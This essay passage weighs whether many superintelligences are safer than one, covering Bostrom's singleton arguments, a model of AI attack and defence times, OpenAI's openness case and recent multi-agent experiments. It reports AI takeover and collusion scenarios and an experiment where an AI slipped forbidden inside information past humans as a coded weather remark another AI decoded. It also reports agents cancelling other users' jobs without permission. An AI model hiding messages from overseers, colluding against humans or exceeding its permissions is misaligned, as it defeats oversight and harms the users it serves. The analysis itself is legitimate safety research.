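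A short lead matters more when progress is fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed pretraining loss for 13 OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR. Loss on their logarithmic scale fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, a three-month lead gives the same advantage in loss as a lead of about 21 months did before.

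That acceleration may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Broader measures of capability don't show the same sudden change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this difference, that models vary in how well they use longer outputs.

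Separate evidence suggests that AI is speeding up its own development. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says that progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast, and that METR guesses this is mostly because of AI. He now thinks explosive growth is more likely but "far from inevitable", because a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold it back.

Nobody outside the companies can measure the gaps between their best models. The chart by Cotra and colleagues includes an unreleased OpenAI model, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that this model is a further step beyond GPT-6.2. If other developers are holding back equally strong models, the race is about as close as it looks from released models, but otherwise OpenAI may have a longer lead. The companies may not know the gaps either. Pachocki hesitated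 to publish the loss figures because they would give competitors a clearer idea of where OpenAI stood.

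## Whether many AIs are safer than one

If several superintelligences kept one another in check, people might be safe even if no one had solved the control problem. Bostrom calls this approach "social integration" and discusses it in chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* (pp. 131–132). His example is a billionaire who sets up a large charitable foundation. The foundation may become more powerful than she is and may not share her goals. But it has to obey the law to avoid fines or closure, and offer its staff acceptable pay. These pressures apply whatever its goals are, and an AI that had to get along with other powers might behave well for the same reasons.

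Bostrom first objects that using legal and economic penalties to restrain AIs presupposes a balance of power. Such penalties can't restrain an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, so the method fails in any fast or medium takeoff in which the winner takes all. Unless the takeoff is slow, developers might have to synchronise their projects so that none pulled ahead. But developers who trusted one another enough to do that could probably also agree to slow down and work on the control problem.

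He also objects that an AI restrained by its rivals would still use what power it had for its own goals. If those goals are arbitrary, such as making paperclips, its makers have wasted that share of influence over the future. Bostrom compares this to letting a random word generator choose the foundation's mission, which is "not a species-level threat, but surely a wasted opportunity". This concedes a lot, because someone who mainly fears extinction would readily accept an AI that made paperclips within the law. The waste is more serious if every AI has arbitrary goals, since people would then have only the influence they had kept for themselves.

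Bostrom doesn't think we can count on an AI coming to share the values of those it lives among, the way people often do. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to stop others from changing that goal, because it would then stop pursuing the original one.

### How many friendly AIs would be enough

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful about a multipolar outcome. In *The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 draft, they suppose that each new superintelligence has a 10% chance of being *aligned*, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned, which may be enough to protect humanity. People might also gain some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do, even if most of the AIs don't share their values.

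Whether many AIs are safer than one depends on how many aligned AIs people would need. Suppose there are 20 superintelligences and each has an independent 10% chance of being aligned. The chance that at least one is aligned is 88%, but it falls to 13% for at least four, 4% for at least five, and less than one in a million for a majority. A single AI would have a 10% chance of being aligned, so 20 AIs are safer than one if four aligned AIs are enough, but more dangerous if people need five.

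The chances might not be independent, either. Bostrom points out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that AIs built from the same template might all have the same flaw. In that case, the 20 AIs would be either all friendly or all hostile, and people would be back to a 10% chance.

The most serious problem is that the unfriendly AIs might ally against humans. Bostrom notes that competition among modern humans did little to help the other hominid species that once shared the planet. Rivals with different goals can still agree to divide up what a weaker party owns. The AIs might even make such an agreement in front of human supervisors. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI had damaging inside information about Microsoft. The researchers had told it not to reveal the information but allowed it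 to talk about the weather. When asked for investment advice, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. The remark puzzled human readers, but another AI decoded it correctly.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that AIs won't settle their conflicts by bargaining, because each would have reason to lie about its strength and the stronger one could always break a deal later. An alliance against humans would be unreliable for the same reasons, but so would the coalitions that people are supposed to join. If the AIs could make lasting deals, most of them might make one at humanity's expense, and if they couldn't, they might fight and people could die in the crossfire. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if long wars were likely enough, a single AI might be the better gamble.

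### Attack, defence and lag

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also model whether several superintelligences would survive, using three lengths of time. *Lag time* is how far the second AI is behind the first. *Attack time* is how long an AI needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disables a rival, and *defence time* is how long the rival needs to prepare a defence against such an attack. The first AI wins if its attack time is shorter than the lag time and defence time combined.

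In one of their examples, an attack takes 100 days to prepare, a defence takes 50, and the second AI starts 51 days after the first. The first AI attacks on day 100, one day before its rival's defence is ready. If a shortage of resources made both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack would come on day 150, but the defence would be ready by day 126, so both AIs would survive.

The length of the takeoff makes no difference in this model, because a longer takeoff delays both AIs equally. Its shape makes no difference either, because the model treats a finished defence as unbeatable, however strong the attacker is. Bostrom, by contrast, argued that a takeoff that speeds up partway through would widen the leader's advantage. An unbeatable defence seems unlikely if the attacker is superintelligent and the defender isn't yet. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the shape of the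 takeoff could matter if the outcome depended on relative strength.

Nobody knows what the real times would be. One set of illustrative probabilities, in which the lag is probably months while attack and defence take days, gives at least a 92% chance that only one AI survives. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think attack may be quicker than defence, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness in a computer system, while the defender has to fix nearly all of them. Their model is therefore a reason to doubt that the outcome they prefer would happen by default.

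Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest several ways to make it more likely. Developers could fix weaknesses in their systems in advance, or make failed attacks worse for the attacker. They could also keep each AI uncertain about its rivals' strength and about whether it was ahead. An AI that might be behind has more reason to defend itself, since an unseen leader could strike first. But this secrecy would make treaties harder to verify, so it is good advice only if the AIs wouldn't keep treaties anyway. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are less sure about encouraging more AI projects. That would shorten the lag between projects but also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build such AIs.

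### OpenAI's case for spreading AI widely

When Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, they also argued for having many AIs. OpenAI wrote on its website that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" (MIT Technology Review, *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, 2015). Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". When Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil", Altman replied that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor, just as the good majority of people contains the bad ones. He added that if there were only one hugely powerful AI and it went wrong, nothing could counteract it.

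In *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander (2015) argues that carelessness is a bigger danger than evil. He imagines a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes her work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while she is still testing, so the most careless developer determines when the AI is first used. Alexander grants that openness makes more sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control.

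Bostrom develops this argument in his 2017 paper. Suppose developers can build part of the control mechanism only once the rest of the AI works, and that this takes six months. A developer with a year's lead can wait and still finish first, but one with a month's lead would have to give up first place. The same is true if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Openness shortens leads because it gives everyone the same algorithms. It also adds competitors, which raises the chance that one will go ahead without safeguards.

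Musk worried about a small group getting all the power. Bostrom separates this from the question of whether there should be a singleton, since a singleton could give everyone a say. He agrees that openness could make it harder for a small group to monopolise AI, but he describes a case in which openness would help one do so. If enough hardware already exists and only one clever idea is missing, open research allows a tiny group to add that idea to everyone else's work. If research were closed, probably only a large organisation would have all the other pieces.

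Bostrom also doubts that openness would produce a varied set of AIs, since developers could save work by using the same code. A single developer could more easily keep several AIs equally strong, but those AIs might be even more alike. Well-designed AIs could also interact badly, as simple trading programs did in the 2010 Flash Crash, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

Similarity among AIs can also cause problems. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing between services with limited capacity. The groups completed fewer tasks when all nine agents received the same number in their input than when each received a different one. In two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate either way, but agents with identical inputs tended to make the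 same choice at the same time.

Bostrom describes one way many AIs could be safer than one. They would have different goals and compete for human customers and investors, and no AI or coalition would be strong enough to seize control. But he thinks this might not last without a state powerful enough to enforce the law on all of them. Without one, people could be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which hoped to stay safe by siding with whichever strong state was going to win.

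### The case against aiming for a singleton

In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), Bryan Caplan considers how a singleton could go wrong. Like Bostrom, he worries that a bad world government would have no better-run neighbours. Totalitarian regimes have tended not to last, because dictators die and their successors are less committed, but technology might solve that problem for them. Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He warns against using other global risks to justify a world government.

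Bostrom could reply that refusing to create a singleton doesn't prevent a tyrant from creating one after gaining a decisive strategic advantage, and that a representative singleton with limited powers might be the best protection against that. This is a good reply if someone is likely to take over anyway, but if a balance of power would otherwise last, creating a singleton introduces the danger that Caplan describes.

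Trying to create a singleton might also start a war. Writers for the Foresight Institute argue that if a country expects a rival's AI to take over the world soon, it has an interest in attacking first. This could happen even if such an AI were impossible, as long as people believed it was possible. Bostrom favours international collaboration on superintelligence partly because it could prevent violent conflict (pp. 249–253). A country with a share in the project would have less reason to bomb it. But it would have to trust that its partners weren't secretly building another AI, and countries that promised to keep the world multipolar would need the same trust in each other.

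Writers from the Foresight Institute would rather bring AIs into civilisation's existing system of voluntary cooperation. Their model is the US Constitution, which gives institutions limited powers and sets them against one another. But the Constitution has a national government to enforce it. Bostrom would count a global version with similar enforcement as a singleton, so much of this disagreement is about what kind of singleton to have.

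Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) argues, more radically, that no singleton could hold together. One reason is that a successful power changes the world until its own values no longer have a clear meaning, which the essay says has happened to liberty in America. Another is that a large power needs specialised parts, such as armies and intelligence agencies, which develop interests of their own. Without an outside enemy, nothing forces them to cooperate. The essay also cites theorems by Gödel, Löb and others about the limits of what a formal system can prove about itself, and the failure of a long research programme to design an AI with provably stable goals.

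Bostrom could answer that a singleton, as he defines it, doesn't need this much unity. The theorems are weaker evidence than they look, because a system can be reliable without being able to prove that it is. The point about internal factions is stronger, since large states do break up. But even a short-lived singleton could kill everyone before it fell apart, and according to the essay itself, a future without a singleton may be "incompatible with natural humanity".

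In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) argues that a singleton is unlikely to form, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware is hard to scale up and competitors are closely matched. He also notes that if one AI did take over, its makers would need to have aligned it perfectly on the first attempt. With several AIs, people might survive a mistake in one, provided the others didn't share it.

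### Bostrom's later proposals

In the 2017 paper, Bostrom worries that some future weapon might be cheap to make and almost impossible to defend against. His example is an engineered microbe that devastates the natural environment. The more independent groups can make it, the more likely one of them is to release it by accident, in a war or as blackmail. He concludes that some form of global coordination may be preferable, and may be easier to achieve if only a few actors have advanced AI at first.

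*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) suggests strengthening existing global institutions for this reason. It also says it might be worth preferring forms of AI development that give "some actor" a decisive strategic advantage, for use if the world needed stabilising. Many powers could go on running their own affairs, but only as long as the strongest one chose not to intervene. Fear of that actor could also provoke the kind of first strike that Foresight Institute describes.

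In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. If the urn contains one, he argues, a general defence would require much more effective global governance and policing able to stop almost anyone from using it. He doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, and he recognises that the surveillance needed for such policing could help a despot. A world with this governance and policing would be a singleton in his broad sense, though it could still have many governments and many AIs.

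His 2025 paper "Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI" proposes that private companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, under government regulation. People and governments around the world would be able to buy shares in these companies. Investors abroad would then gain from a company's success and might be less tempted to sabotage it. The proposal doesn't require either a singleton or a multipolar outcome, because people could own shares in one dominant company or in several rivals. Shareholders might have little control if the AI escaped its makers or the company's home government took it over.

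### One agent for everyone or one each

Experiments with current AI agents offer some evidence about how well many AIs work together. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios in which several users had to share something scarce. In some runs, a single coordinator agent served all the users. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents either could or couldn't message one another.

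In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The coordinator running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams achieved 30% when they could exchange messages and 7% when they couldn't. The larger teams were often passive. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. Agents running the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. These runs usually had better overall results than runs of the same scenario without interference, so a better result for the group could be worse for individual users.

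The coordinator also did better when agents placed group orders and shared a queue for software changes. The results were more mixed in a simulated clinic, where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages but only 69.5% with them. When the researchers told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment and act on whatever they learned about a patient, the teams' success rate rose to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator.

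These results support Bostrom's view that separate agents can leave everyone worse off even when good compromises are available. But the coordinator worked for all the users and could not take over the world, so the experiments don't test whether a single superintelligence would stay loyal. Doubt about that loyalty is the main reason for wanting several. Superintelligences might also be much better than today's models at noticing messages and setting priorities.

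The teams didn't always need a single agent in charge. In the software queue, Opus 5 agents that knew which changes mattered most achieved about 97% of the best possible result without a leader, compared with 92% for the coordinator. The researchers supplied those priorities and the agents accepted them, whereas rival superintelligences would have to bargain over priorities themselves.
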